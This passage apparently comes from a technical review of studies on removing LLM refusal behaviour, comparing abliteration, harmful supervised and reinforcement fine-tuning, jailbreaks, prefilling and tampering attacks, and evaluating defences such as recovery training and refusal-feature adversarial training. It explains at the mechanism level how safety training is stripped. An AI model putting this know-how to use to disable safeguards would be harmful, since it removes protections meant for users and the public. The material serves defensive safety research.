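Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, compared abliteration directly with two kinds of harmful fine-tuning. They started each time from the same chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained the models to imitate harmful answers to 64 requests. For reinforcement learning, they used the same number of requests but supplied no answers. The model wrote several answers to each request, and a second model gave higher scores to those that broke a safety policy more seriously. Training then reinforced each answer according to

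A = (r − r̄) / s,

where r is its score, r̄ the average for that group of answers and s their standard deviation. Reinforcement learning thus works on answers the model already produces, while supervised training can push it towards text it would have been unlikely to write.

On two sets of direct harmful requests, all three methods brought the harmfulness score close to the maximum of 5. Kabir and Tiganj then looked for differences between the methods despite the similar scores.

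The researchers asked the models to judge harmful requests without answering them. The models rated how far a request violated safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it and how much usable harmful guidance it sought. They answered with letters that stood for points on a scale, and the researchers read each judgement from the letters' probabilities. After reinforcement learning, both models judged requests much as the originals did, even though they complied with the harmful requests. After supervised fine-tuning, the judgements collapsed. Abliteration left Llama's judgements almost unchanged and weakened Qwen's, but less than supervised fine-tuning did.

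The results for reinforcement learning and for abliterated Llama fit the evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. They also suggest that both methods disrupt a step between recognising harm and refusing. But an explicit judgement of harmfulness is also behaviour, so a model could retain the internal signal and still answer badly if training had damaged its ability to follow the question.

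That concern is serious for supervised fine-tuning, which damaged general ability far more than the other methods. The scores below are percentages, and higher is better.

| Model and test | Original | Reinforcement learning | Abliteration | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, school mathematics | 83.8 | 83.7 | 84.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen, following instructions | 68.9 | 66.8 | 69.5 | 24.9 |
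| Qwen, programming | 85.4 | 84.1 | 84.8 | 71.3 |
| Llama, school mathematics | 76.9 | 77.5 | 77.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama, following instructions | 60.3 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 23.6 |
| Llama, programming | 68.3 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 0.0 |

A model that answers only 2.4% of school mathematics problems correctly has lost much more than its tendency to refuse, so its poor judgements about harm may be part of this general failure. Reinforcement learning also made Llama worse in ways these tests don't show. It lowered Llama's truthfulness score from 55.0 to 45.0, whereas abliteration lowered it to 50.8.

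### Similarity of representations

To compare the models' internal representations, Kabir and Tiganj gave them 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. One of their measures was centred kernel alignment. Let X and Y be tables of activations from two models, with a row for each prompt and the average row subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 if the models arrange the prompts in the same pattern, even if one pattern is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other. Their second measure, representational similarity analysis, compares the distances between every pair of prompts in one model with the same distances in the other.

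By both measures, supervised fine-tuning changed the models most and reinforcement learning changed them least. After reinforcement learning, the models differed from the originals mainly in later layers, while abliterated Llama began to differ at a much earlier layer.

These measures describe the whole arrangement of prompts inside the model, so they are a poor guide to whether refusal is intact. A model can lose one important direction out of thousands with little effect on its overall similarity to the original. The scores support the claim that supervised training caused broad changes, but they can't show that reinforcement learning preserved the refusal mechanism.

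The team also used reinforcement learning to train models on only eight requests each, all from a single category of harm, such as deception or privacy violations. These models complied with requests across 16 categories, with an average harmfulness of about 4.6, and scored only slightly higher on the category used for training. The model trained on privacy requests was the main exception. If a model had separate refusal mechanisms for each kind of harm, training on one kind should have left most of the others working. The result is evidence that models refuse different kinds of harm through a shared mechanism, but it doesn't show whether different attacks disable that mechanism in the same way.

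Reinforcement learning also weakened refusals unrelated to harm. When asked about things that do not exist, the original Llama model made up information 16% of the time. The rate was 97% after reinforcement learning, 98% after supervised fine-tuning and 12.5% after abliteration. When the team trained the reinforcement-learned model further to admit its limits, the rate fell to 2%, but the model still complied with most harmful requests. In Llama, abliteration affected refusal of harmful requests more selectively than reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning did, but in Qwen, which already made things up 61% of the time, abliteration raised the rate to 75.5%.

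### Restoring the refusal direction

The repair experiment by Kabir and Tiganj is the closest available test of the prediction that restoring one signal should reverse every attack. They took the original model's refusal direction v and measured an activation's component along it in the original model (a₀) and in the altered one (a). They then replaced the altered activation h with

h + λ(a₀ − a)v.

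With λ = 1, this restores the original component exactly and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. The researchers tried different layers and strengths and compared the results with those from random directions.

Before the repair, the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts along v was almost absent in the abliterated models. Supervised fine-tuning preserved more of it, and reinforcement learning preserved much more still. The repair strongly restored refusal after abliteration, partly restored it after reinforcement learning and had essentially no effect after supervised fine-tuning. The order was the same in Qwen and Llama.

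It is unsurprising that the repair worked on abliterated models, because it puts back the component that abliteration removed. The size of this component does not seem to control refusal in all three cases, since the models trained with reinforcement learning retained the most of it but were at least as harmful as the others. In the supervised models, restoring the component did not restore refusal, so its loss cannot fully explain their compliance.

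Reinforcement learning is hard to repair in this way. For example, if the component is 6 in the original model, 0 after abliteration and 5 after reinforcement learning, the repair at λ = 1 adds 6 to the abliterated model's component but only 1 to the reinforcement-learned model's. If the reinforcement-learned model still complies with its component back at 6, something else must have changed, such as how later layers respond to the component or how strongly they promote compliance.

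The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of cause. The reported results come from the best combination of layer and strength, and some strengths restored more than the attack had removed. The repair score also measures only refusals of harmful requests, not whether the repaired models still answered harmless ones. These weaknesses matter most for the partial repair after reinforcement learning, because a strong enough push can force refusals regardless of what the attack changed. They matter less for the failed repair after supervised fine-tuning, where even the best setting did not work.

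### Problems with the three-way comparison

Kabir and Tiganj argue that reinforcement learning leaves a model responsive to safety reminders, while supervised fine-tuning makes it insensitive to them. They tested this by asking each model to consider whether a request was unsafe before answering it. The table gives average harmfulness without and with the reminder.

| Model | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
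|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5.0 → 1.0 | 4.8 → 4.1 |
| Llama | 5.0 → 2.7 | 4.9 → 2.5 |

The claim fits Qwen but not Llama. In Llama, the supervised model's score fell by 2.4 points and the reinforcement-learned model's by 2.3, and the supervised model ended with the lower score. The supervised model follows instructions so badly that it might have given a confused, and therefore harmless, answer to a longer prompt instead of deliberately refusing. But then its low score would be poor evidence about safety, so the Llama result cannot support the claimed difference either way.

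The three methods were also not equally harmful on every test. On another collection of harmful requests, the researchers checked whether each answer was both compliant and valid. For Llama, 66.4% of answers passed after reinforcement learning and 60.0% after abliteration, but only 30.9% after supervised fine-tuning, not far above the original model's 21.8%. For Qwen, the figures were 56.2%, 53.8% and 54.0%, in the same order. The comparison assumes that the methods are equally harmful, so it is more reliable for Qwen than for Llama.

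The training settings also differed. The learning rate, which scales each weight update, was 100 times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning, and the number of updates was different. Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that these choices may partly explain why supervised fine-tuning did more damage. They found that stopping it earlier preserved more of the model's ability but left the model less compliant. They also trained each version only once, so some of the results could be due to chance differences between runs. Their experiment shows that these supervised models were broadly damaged, but not that supervised fine-tuning necessarily causes such damage.

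### Restoring the whole activation

Lee and colleagues provide an independent check on the repair result, with repeated training runs and a less restrictive intervention. They ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side on the same tokens. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's entire activations with the original's, while it processed the prompt and at every step of the answer. This changes every component of the activations, so it does not depend on finding the right direction.

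Replacing activations in early layers had little effect, but beyond a certain depth refusal returned rather abruptly. This happened about halfway through the network in Llama-3.1-8B, and between about halfway and four fifths of the way through in the other models. Activations from a harmless prompt did not restore refusal, so the effect depended on what the activations contained. The layers after the replacement still used the fine-tuned weights, so they could still produce a refusal when they received the original activations.

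Restoring only the refusal direction recovered little in Llama-3.1-8B, as Kabir and Tiganj also found. This makes it less likely that their repair failed only because of excessive training. Lee and colleagues also tried to summarise the full replacement as a change along a single direction. This recovered little in Llama-3.1-8B and Yi-1.5-9B but could reproduce the full effect in OLMo-2-13B, so a single direction may be enough to describe harmful fine-tuning in some models but not others.

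The team then tested whether the depth at which refusal returned marked a fixed weak point. They froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the fine-tuning with 100 harmful examples. The refusal rate still fell to 3% or less in all six models, although a safety classifier rated the answers as less harmful than before. In Llama, the depth at which the original activations restored refusal moved from the middle of the network to near its end.

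Training on the same harmful examples can therefore disable refusal at different depths, depending on which weights the training can change. This fits the weak hypothesis, in which damage to any of several steps is enough. The strong hypothesis could also explain the difference in depth if both forms of training ultimately suppressed the same signal. However, that signal is unlikely to be the original refusal direction, because repair along a single direction failed in Llama.

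## Correlations between attacks across many models

Under the common-cause hypothesis, a model that resists one of the three attacks well should also resist the others, and a single number could describe its robustness. Researchers can test this without looking inside the models by running the same attacks on many of them and checking whether the success rates are correlated.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) ran 11 attacks on two sets of models, all versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first set had 65 models trained to forget hazardous biology, and the second had nine that differed in how they had learned to refuse.

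### Eleven attacks on 65 models

The 65 models came from unlearning, training that aims to remove particular knowledge and leave other abilities intact. The team applied eight unlearning methods, saved eight versions of the model during each, and added one public model. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the original model scored 70%, and guessing would give about 25%. The team measured an attack's success by the number of points it added to a model's score.

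Five attacks changed only the input. Three searched automatically for effective text, one used a second model to write it, and one used a prompt the team wrote by hand. The other six attacks tampered with the model. Two added optimised disturbances to the activations, one pruned the model by setting its least important weights to zero, and one fine-tuned it on harmless text. The remaining two used adversarial fine-tuning, which aims to bring the knowledge back. One changed all the weights, and the other trained small added modules.

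The study did not test abliteration, so it tells us more about jailbreaks and fine-tuning than about abliteration. The most similar attack it tested perturbs the model's activations, but the attacker optimises those perturbations for success and does not delete a chosen direction.

The table shows test scores for the best version from four of the unlearning methods.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
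|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting activations | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Imitating a model without the knowledge | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Scrambling activations | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Training against simulated fine-tuning | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The first model looks almost perfectly robust to prompts, but tampering restored nearly everything that appeared to have been removed. The last model resisted tampering much better, but it had also lost most of its conversational ability. High resistance to input attacks therefore doesn't guarantee high resistance to tampering. The two kinds of resistance could still be correlated, because correlation depends on whether the models that do worse than average under one attack also do worse than average under another.

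### How principal component analysis works

Che and colleagues summarised the results with principal component analysis, a method for finding a few patterns that account for most of the differences between models. Suppose four models have the following attack success rates (the numbers are invented).

| Model | Suffix | Roleplay | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 90 |
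| C | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 50 |

Each column averages 50. Subtracting the averages leaves (30, 30, 0) for model A, which is a mixture of two patterns:

(30, 30, 0) = 20 × (1, 1, 1) + 10 × (1, 1, −2).

In the first pattern, the results for all three attacks rise or fall together. In the second, fine-tuning moves in the opposite direction from the two prompts. The other models are mixtures of the same patterns. B is 20 of the first and −10 of the second, C is −20 and 10, and D is −20 and −10.

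These patterns are the principal components, ranked by how much of the variation they explain. The squared deviations from the averages add up to 7,200. The first component contributes 4 × 20² × 3 = 4,800 of this, or 67%, and the second contributes 4 × 10² × 6 = 2,400, or 33%.

Two components explain all the variation among the three attacks, even though the correlation between the suffix and fine-tuning columns is only 0.32. Two are enough because the suffix and roleplay columns are identical, so the table contains only two distinct attacks. A small number of components can therefore mean that the researchers chose similar attacks.

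### Three components for eleven attacks

Che and colleagues gave more weight to models that had lost the hazardous knowledge but kept their other abilities. Three components explained 89% of the variation across the 11 attacks. They suggested that different attacks exploit models through related mechanisms.

The first component set the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks apart from the other nine. If models differed mainly in an overall robustness that protected them against every attack, the first component should have been closer to weighting all eleven attacks equally.

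The correlations between individual attacks help explain why so few components were enough. Across the 65 models, the five input attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with one another, so they behaved almost like a single attack. Tampering attacks generally had weaker and more varied correlations, both with one another and with input attacks. The two adversarial fine-tuning attacks correlated less with each other than the input attacks did with the disturbances to activations.

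Che and colleagues also suggest, in an appendix, that tampering reaches vulnerabilities through different mechanisms than input attacks do. This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that the mechanisms are related, and the number of components doesn't show which is correct.

### Which tampering attacks predict input attacks

Four kinds of tampering tended to succeed on the same models as input attacks: the two disturbances to activations, pruning, and fine-tuning on harmless text. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning don't target the hidden knowledge, so their success may reflect how easily any disturbance upsets the unlearning rather than a specific weak point.

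The better of the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. Adversarial fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what a prompt might achieve, but is a poor guide to which models are easiest to attack with prompts.

Che and colleagues also tried to predict the worst input attack on each model from the results of other attacks. When they used four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83 if the four could include tampering attacks. Tampering attacks did not improve predictions of the average input attack. The team attributes this to input attacks being so alike that they already predict one another well.

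For a stricter test, the team used an attack from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Only the co-authors from the institute knew how it worked. The correlations were weaker than before, but the results of pruning and harmless fine-tuning still tracked the attack's success. Adversarial fine-tuning did at least as well as the institute's attack on 60 of the 65 models.

The results carried over less well to a different test of biological knowledge, also from the institute. After the team controlled for the models' scores on the original test, success at tampering predicted little about scores on the new one, again except for pruning and harmless fine-tuning.

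### Nine models that differ in refusal

The second set of models is more directly relevant to refusal. It contained the original chat model, seven versions with further refusal training and one version trained to comply with every request. The team measured how much each attack increased harmful answers.

In this set, three components explained 96% of the variation, and every attack had the same sign in the first component. That looks more like a single scale of robustness. But Che and colleagues found no clear correlation here between tampering and input attacks, although tampering success did correlate with the success of a proprietary multi-turn attack from Haize Labs.

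Nine models are too few to settle the matter. With the averages subtracted, nine rows of data have at most eight components. If all eight were equally large, three would explain 37.5% of the variance, and random variation alone would push the share of the largest three above that. The 96% is still high, but it is weaker evidence than the same figure from hundreds of models. The missing correlation is also weak evidence, because with nine independent models a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to pass the usual 5% significance test.

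The model that complied with everything may also distort the result. It already answered harmful requests, so no attack could raise its score much. Including a model with small increases under every attack raises the correlations between attacks, whatever mechanisms they use.

Parallel analysis, a standard check, compares the components with those from random data of the same size. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, used it in one version of its analysis, with 18 models. The first component explained 40.8% of the variation, but no component was larger than chance could produce, so the paper does not infer an underlying safety factor.

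### Correlation without a shared mechanism

Even a strong correlation between attacks could arise from overall defence strength. Suppose each model has two unconnected safeguards, one against prompts and one against fine-tuning, with strengths s + e₁ and s + e₂. Here s is the developer's general effort on safety, and e₁ and e₂ are independent variations of equal size. The correlation between the two strengths is

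var(s) / (var(s) + var(e)).

If general effort has four times the variance of the individual safeguards, the correlation is 0.8. The safeguards still share no parts, and an attack on one would leave the other intact.

The 65 unlearned models have a similar problem. An early version that still scores 60% on the biology test has little lost knowledge to recover, so every attack on it will seem weak. A later version that scores 26% has much more to recover. Progress in unlearning could therefore make the attacks' measured strengths correlate. The weighting reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because later versions also differ in how much knowledge they have lost. Versions saved from the same training run also resemble one another, so the set contains far fewer than 65 independent cases. Che and colleagues warn that their data points are not independent.

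Unlearning also differs from refusal, because a refusing model recognises a harmful request and declines it, while an unlearned model tries to answer and gets the answer wrong. Attacks on unlearned models might all exploit the way training hid the knowledge, which would be little evidence about the refusal signal. The unlearned models are therefore less relevant to the common-cause hypothesis, even though they are the larger and more informative set.

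Llama-3-8B may not be typical either. Hossain and colleagues found that, after tampering, instruction-tuned models were somewhat less harmful than their base versions in the Qwen3 family but more harmful in the Llama 3 family.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) applied factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis, to models' responses to harmful prompts in several languages. One factor dominated, and the paper explicitly concludes from this that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism, citing Arditi and colleagues as support. The conclusion may be right, since experiments inside models also support it, but the factor analysis shows only that models that refuse one kind of harm tend to refuse others. Developers who train against every kind of harm at once would produce that pattern even if the model handled each kind separately.

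A larger sample suggests that a single number can't capture a model's safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 models from many developers on eight safety tests. One factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' abilities, and three explained 77%. Truthfulness had almost no correlation (0.01) with strictness about refusing.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' results also suggest that resistance to different prompts might go together because a model that is quick to refuse will resist many prompts, including some it should answer. Two tests that reward refusing harmful requests had a correlation of 0.89 with each other, and both had correlations of about −0.7 with a test that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. These were mostly tests of ordinary behaviour, not attacks, and the researchers caution that their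 names for the factors are summaries, not established properties of models.

Other traits can lower the correlation between attacks and hide a shared weakness. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that models with higher scores on a general knowledge test complied less often with direct harmful requests but more often with a jailbreak made of meaningful instructions. The paper attributes this to more capable models being better both at recognising obvious harm and at following disguised requests. If so, greater capability would lower one success rate and raise the other even if both attacks acted on the same part of the model.

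Murphy and colleagues compared prompts instead of models. They found that jailbreak prompts that were stronger on their own also tended to be stronger when combined with fine-tuning, though they had few data points. This links the two kinds of attack, but a prompt might be stronger in both settings simply because it pushes harder towards compliance.

### Identical training, different jailbreaks

Che and colleagues compared models that all descend from one pretrained model, so we can't tell from them how much vulnerability depends on the pretraining run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets. The three differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The researchers then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in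 different orders, which produced 150 models with 1 billion weights each.

Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The team recorded the share of answers to each prompt that were not refusals, then correlated these shares between pairs of models. Because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of each share, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. The team corrected for this by dividing the observed correlation r by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how consistent each model's own results are. For one group of models, the correction raised the correlation from 0.919 to 0.982.

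In the table, a prompt counts as reliably breaking a model if the model fails to refuse it at least 90% of the time. The last column covers jailbreak templates, which are fixed texts that can be wrapped around any request. It gives the chance that a template that beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model lost to it on the second.

| What two models share | Correlation across prompts | Prompts that reliably break one and also the other | Template ranking reversed |
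|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Repeating pretraining changed which jailbreaks worked far more than repeating the safety training did, and changing the data as well made little further difference. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for two models from the same pretraining run 67% of the time, compared with only 27% for two models from separate runs on the same data.

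The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model still worked about 93% as often on a model from another run with the same data. Much of this agreement arose because some templates worked well against every model and some requests were hard for every model to refuse. When the team removed those two effects from a subset of the prompts, the gap between the correlation among siblings and the correlation among models from different runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

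How often a model breaks and which prompts break it have different causes. The pretraining data accounted for about 49% of the variation in the models' average vulnerability, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety training for 19%, all with wide margins of error. Two models can therefore have the same average attack success rate but fail on different prompts, which a single robustness number would not show.

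The classifier that labelled the answers counted too many of them as compliant. Its labels gave an average vulnerability of 52.8%, which a correction based on human labels lowered to 27.8%. The main result does not seem to depend on this error, since human labels for four of the models also showed siblings agreeing more closely than models from different runs. The pattern also held in models with 150 and 300 million weights, but nobody has repeated the experiment on large models.

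### Removing the refusal direction from twelve of the models

Chang and colleagues then abliterated twelve models, built from three pretraining runs on the same data, by removing each model's own refusal direction. The share of plain harmful requests that the models did not refuse rose from 26.4% to 94.1% on average, and sharply in all twelve. Removing a random direction instead, which they tried in three of the models, changed the share by at most 2.5 percentage points.

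Models can differ in which jailbreaks work on them and still all be vulnerable to abliteration. Abliteration worked so well on every model tested that its success rate could hardly differ between models that resist jailbreaks and models that don't. A weak correlation between the success of abliteration and that of jailbreaks would therefore be poor evidence that they exploit different weaknesses.

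The directions themselves looked unrelated across pretraining runs. Siblings from the same run had refusal directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.947, while those of models from different runs were almost exactly at right angles. Removing another run's direction had almost no effect on refusal. But separately trained models have no reason to use the same coordinates for the same information, just as two maps can show the same town with north at different edges. To line the models up, the team ran both on the same instructions and looked for the rotation Q that minimises

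‖XQ − Y‖², with QᵀQ = I,

where X and Y hold the two models' activations. The condition on Q means that it preserves lengths and angles, so it can turn a direction but not stretch the space to create a useful one.

After rotation, a direction from another run had on average 90% of the effect of the model's own direction. A control rotation, fitted to mismatched prompts, averaged only 4%. The rotated direction passed the team's test in 11 of the 12 models. To pass, it needed at least half the effect of the model's own direction and a clear advantage over the control.

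This suggests that the pretraining runs produced similar refusal mechanisms in different coordinates, but it does not prove that the mechanisms are the same. Some rotated directions only loosely matched the model's own direction but still removed most refusals, while some close matches worked less well. In addition, about half the data used to fit the rotation came from formatting tokens that every prompt shares, and excluding them made the match much worse for some models.

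The team also tested whether the refusal signal could explain why two models are vulnerable to different jailbreaks. For pairs of models from different runs, they checked whether the model with the stronger signal on a prompt was also less vulnerable to it. In the twelve models, the correlation was 0.362 at the position they had fixed in advance. An exploratory search then suggested that the correlation would be stronger at the last token before the answer, late in the network. At that position, it was 0.575 on 72 new pairs trained on other datasets.

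Squaring 0.575 gives about 0.33, so differences in the refusal signal account for roughly a third of the variation in vulnerability. As with other measurements at the last token, some of that third may arise because the signal reflects the model's decision rather than causing it. The other two thirds could come from parts of the model that this direction doesn't capture, or from what happens after the answer begins. So even among models with the same training and similar responses to abliteration, the strength of one signal only partly predicts which jailbreaks will succeed.

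## Defences against jailbreaks and refusal removal, tested on other attacks

Correlations across models are hard to interpret because models differ in many ways. Testing a defence is closer to a controlled experiment, since researchers change one model in a known way and then try attacks they did not use in training. The strong hypothesis predicts that the defence will also protect against those attacks.

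Under the weak hypothesis, defences against refusal removal may also protect against jailbreaks, but not the other way round. Training a model to refuse without the refusal signal should also help against prompts that lower the signal, whereas making the signal harder for a prompt to lower doesn't help once someone deletes it.

### Recovering from a harmful opening

Qi and colleagues tried to deepen refusal with recovery examples. Each one contains a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. Training minimises

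−log p(r | x, h₁ … hₖ),

so the model learns to refuse even after it has begun to comply. Half the time k is zero, which is ordinary refusal training, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The resulting text breaks off in the middle of a harmful answer and starts to refuse. The team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of them, mixed with everyday instructions and the model's own earlier answers to keep its normal behaviour stable.

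The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five harmful tokens prefilled, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. The model's divergence from the base model at later tokens also increased, while its general helpfulness score fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Protection carried over to two attacks that were not in the training. Adversarial suffixes succeeded on 19.0% of requests in AdvBench, down from 65.6%, and on 18.4% of a second set, down from 36.5%. Sampling many answers under different settings and keeping the most harmful one succeeded on 11.3% of the second set, down from 54.9%. The suffix test was fairly demanding, because the team optimised new suffixes against the defended model and reported the three most successful of ten attempts. But they optimised the suffixes only to produce an agreeable opening, which this model has learned to abandon, so targeting later tokens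 would be a harder test.

The same model was only partly protected against fine-tuning. The table gives attack success rates after different kinds of further training. The hidden-trigger attack trains the model to comply only when a secret phrase appears.

| Further training | Original model | Model trained on recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| New identity | 79.5% | 53.9% |
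| Hidden trigger (phrase present) | 90.9% | 80.0% |
| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |

Recovery examples helped most when the fine-tuning data was harmless, but the simpler precaution of gradually increasing the size of the updates at the start of training did nearly as well. With it, the original model's rate after learning to summarise conversations was only 3.8%. Harmful data is harder to defend against, probably because its complete harmful answers can undo refusal at later tokens as well as at the first few.

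### Refusing without the refusal direction

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, based a defence on the idea that jailbreaks work in the same way as abliteration. To test this idea first, they collected successful prompts from four jailbreak methods against Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. While each model processed these prompts, they reset the component of its activations along the refusal direction to the average for the original harmful requests. This sharply reduced the success of all four methods, and they saw no loss in the quality of the models' answers.

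The experiment restored about as much of the signal as the jailbreaks had removed, so it is good evidence that one component controls whether many jailbreaks work. The finding does not extend to all three attacks, because a similar repair by Kabir and Tiganj had essentially no effect after supervised harmful fine-tuning.

The repair may have partly restored the model's recognition of harm. Yu and colleagues took their direction from the last token of the user's turn, and Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of a request reflect harmfulness more than refusal. Restored recognition of harm would explain why the repair worked on rewritten requests. In *HARC*'s measurements, such requests reversed Llama's harmfulness signal but left its refusal signal active.

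The defence, refusal feature adversarial training, teaches a model to refuse while its refusal direction is missing. Let h stand for the activations on a harmful request, and r for the difference between the harmful and harmless averages at each layer. The loss for that request is

−p log P(refusal | h − r) − (1 − p) log P(refusal | h),

where p is the probability of subtracting r. The model must then learn to detect harm from whatever information remains. The team left the activations for harmless requests alone and trained the model to answer those helpfully. They also recalculated r every few steps, since training moves it. In normal use, the finished model runs without any subtraction.

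The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, before and after the training.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 27.1 → 13.3 | 63.5 → 16.6 | 61.4 → 11.6 |
| Rewriting by a second model | 29.9 → 11.5 | 69.7 → 21.8 | 38.4 → 8.8 |
| Prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm | 2.1 → 0.9 | 77.4 → 28.5 | 13.0 → 6.5 |
| Human-written templates | 7.1 → 5.5 | 72.9 → 6.5 | 26.2 → 9.9 |
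| Removing the refusal direction | 53.3 → 10.4 | 85.6 → 21.1 | 92.8 → 18.8 |

The models achieved this while still answering harmless prompts that sound alarming. How often they did so changed by less than a percentage point in Llama and Gemma and fell by four points in Mistral. After ordinary refusal training on the same data, suffix attacks still succeeded 28.3% to 57.5% of the time, so most of the gain against suffixes came from training without the direction.

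Two other defences that Yu and colleagues tested protected much less well against removal of the refusal direction than against suffixes. Both train a model against optimised disturbances, one applied to its input vectors and the other to its residual stream. In Llama, they cut the success rate of suffixes to 11.8% and 9.1%, slightly better than the new method, but removing the refusal direction still worked 36.5% and 45.0% of the time. A model can therefore become harder to jailbreak while still depending heavily on one direction, as the weak hypothesis allows.

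Some suffixes still worked, often by making the model answer in another language or in slang. The team had calculated the direction from ordinary English instructions and suggested using more varied instructions. Their main experiments did not include fine-tuning.

### Separating prefilling from abliteration

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, combined this approach with recovery examples. They calculated one refusal direction r from the original model and kept it fixed. During training, they changed the activation h at layer l and token t to

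h′ = h − Qₗ Mₗₜ (r·h) r,

where Q and M are random switches, each equal to 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Any given activation thus loses its component along r about a quarter of the time. The team also started some training answers with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text.

They tested the two ingredients separately on Llama-3-8B, with these attack success rates.

| Training | Code | Suffix | Removing the direction | Prefilling |
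|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 24.0% | 92.5% | 86.8% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 58.8% | 62.0% | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| With harmful openings | 46.7% | 50.0% | 77.7% | 3.0% |
| With random removal of the direction | 5.2% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| With both | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Each part of the training almost eliminated the attack it imitated and barely affected the other. A model trained to refuse without its usual signal still continued prefilled harmful answers, and one trained to stop partway through a harmful answer still needed that signal to refuse. This is strong evidence that prefilling and abliteration exploit different weaknesses, at least in this model.

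The suffix results may explain why some jailbreaks seem to fit both accounts. Suffixes still succeeded half the time against either ingredient alone, but only 2% of the time against the combination. A suffix might work either by lowering the refusal signal or by forcing an opening that the model then continues, so a defence has to block both. The suffix rates come from only 100 requests, but repeated runs gave similar results for three of the defences in the table, including the combination.

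The fully defended Llama model refused 29.0% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, while the one with ordinary refusal training refused 39.5% and was still easy to attack, so excessive refusal does not explain the results either. Removing the direction more often during training did increase these refusals, to 49.5% when the switches were always on.

The combined method failed in two notable cases. In Mistral-7B, the code attack still succeeded 73.5% of the time, down from 86.5%. In Llama-2-7B, removing the original refusal direction no longer worked at all, but removing a new direction calculated from the defended model worked 36.9% of the time. Training had evidently moved part of the refusal mechanism to a new direction, where an attacker could still find it. Xie and colleagues excluded fine-tuning attacks from their study.

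### Safety measures during pretraining

Another way to make refusal less dependent on one direction is to build safety into a model during pretraining. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested this on versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights, that an earlier project had pretrained with different combinations of safety measures. These measures were keeping only text that classifiers rated as safe, rewriting unsafe passages as educational or cautionary ones, adding tags that marked harmful material, and including conversations in which an assistant refused.

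The team tested each version on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after abliteration. The version with filtered and rewritten text refused the most harmful prompts before abliteration but lost many of those refusals afterward. Adding either tags or refusal conversations reduced the loss, and the version with every measure lost the least. The team thinks this is because varied measures spread safety signals more widely, which would give the model the kind of backup that most models lack under the weak hypothesis. However, with only 50 harmful prompts, a refusal rate near one half has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

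The attack may also have been weak. According to the paper, the team subtracted each set's average from its activations and then found the direction in which the remaining activations varied most. The subtraction erases the difference between the two averages, which is the usual refusal direction. Removing the direction they found affected refusal in several models but had no effect on the Qwen 3 model they tested, although Winninger had disabled refusal in small Qwen 3 models with the usual method.

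The study also counted refusals without measuring the harm in the answers, so it can't show whether filtering the pretraining text reduced the harmful knowledge in the resulting versions. Agnihotri and colleagues didn't test the same versions against jailbreaks or fine-tuning either.

### Training against a harm detector

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a defence that doesn't teach refusal at all. Its team started with an abliterated version of Llama-3-8B and with an early Mistral-7B model that had little safety training. As the model wrote answers, a probe gave each token's activation h a score

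z = w·h + b,

where a positive score indicates harm. Training adjusted the model to reduce max(0, 1 + z), which falls to zero once the score reaches −1. A second term kept answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones.

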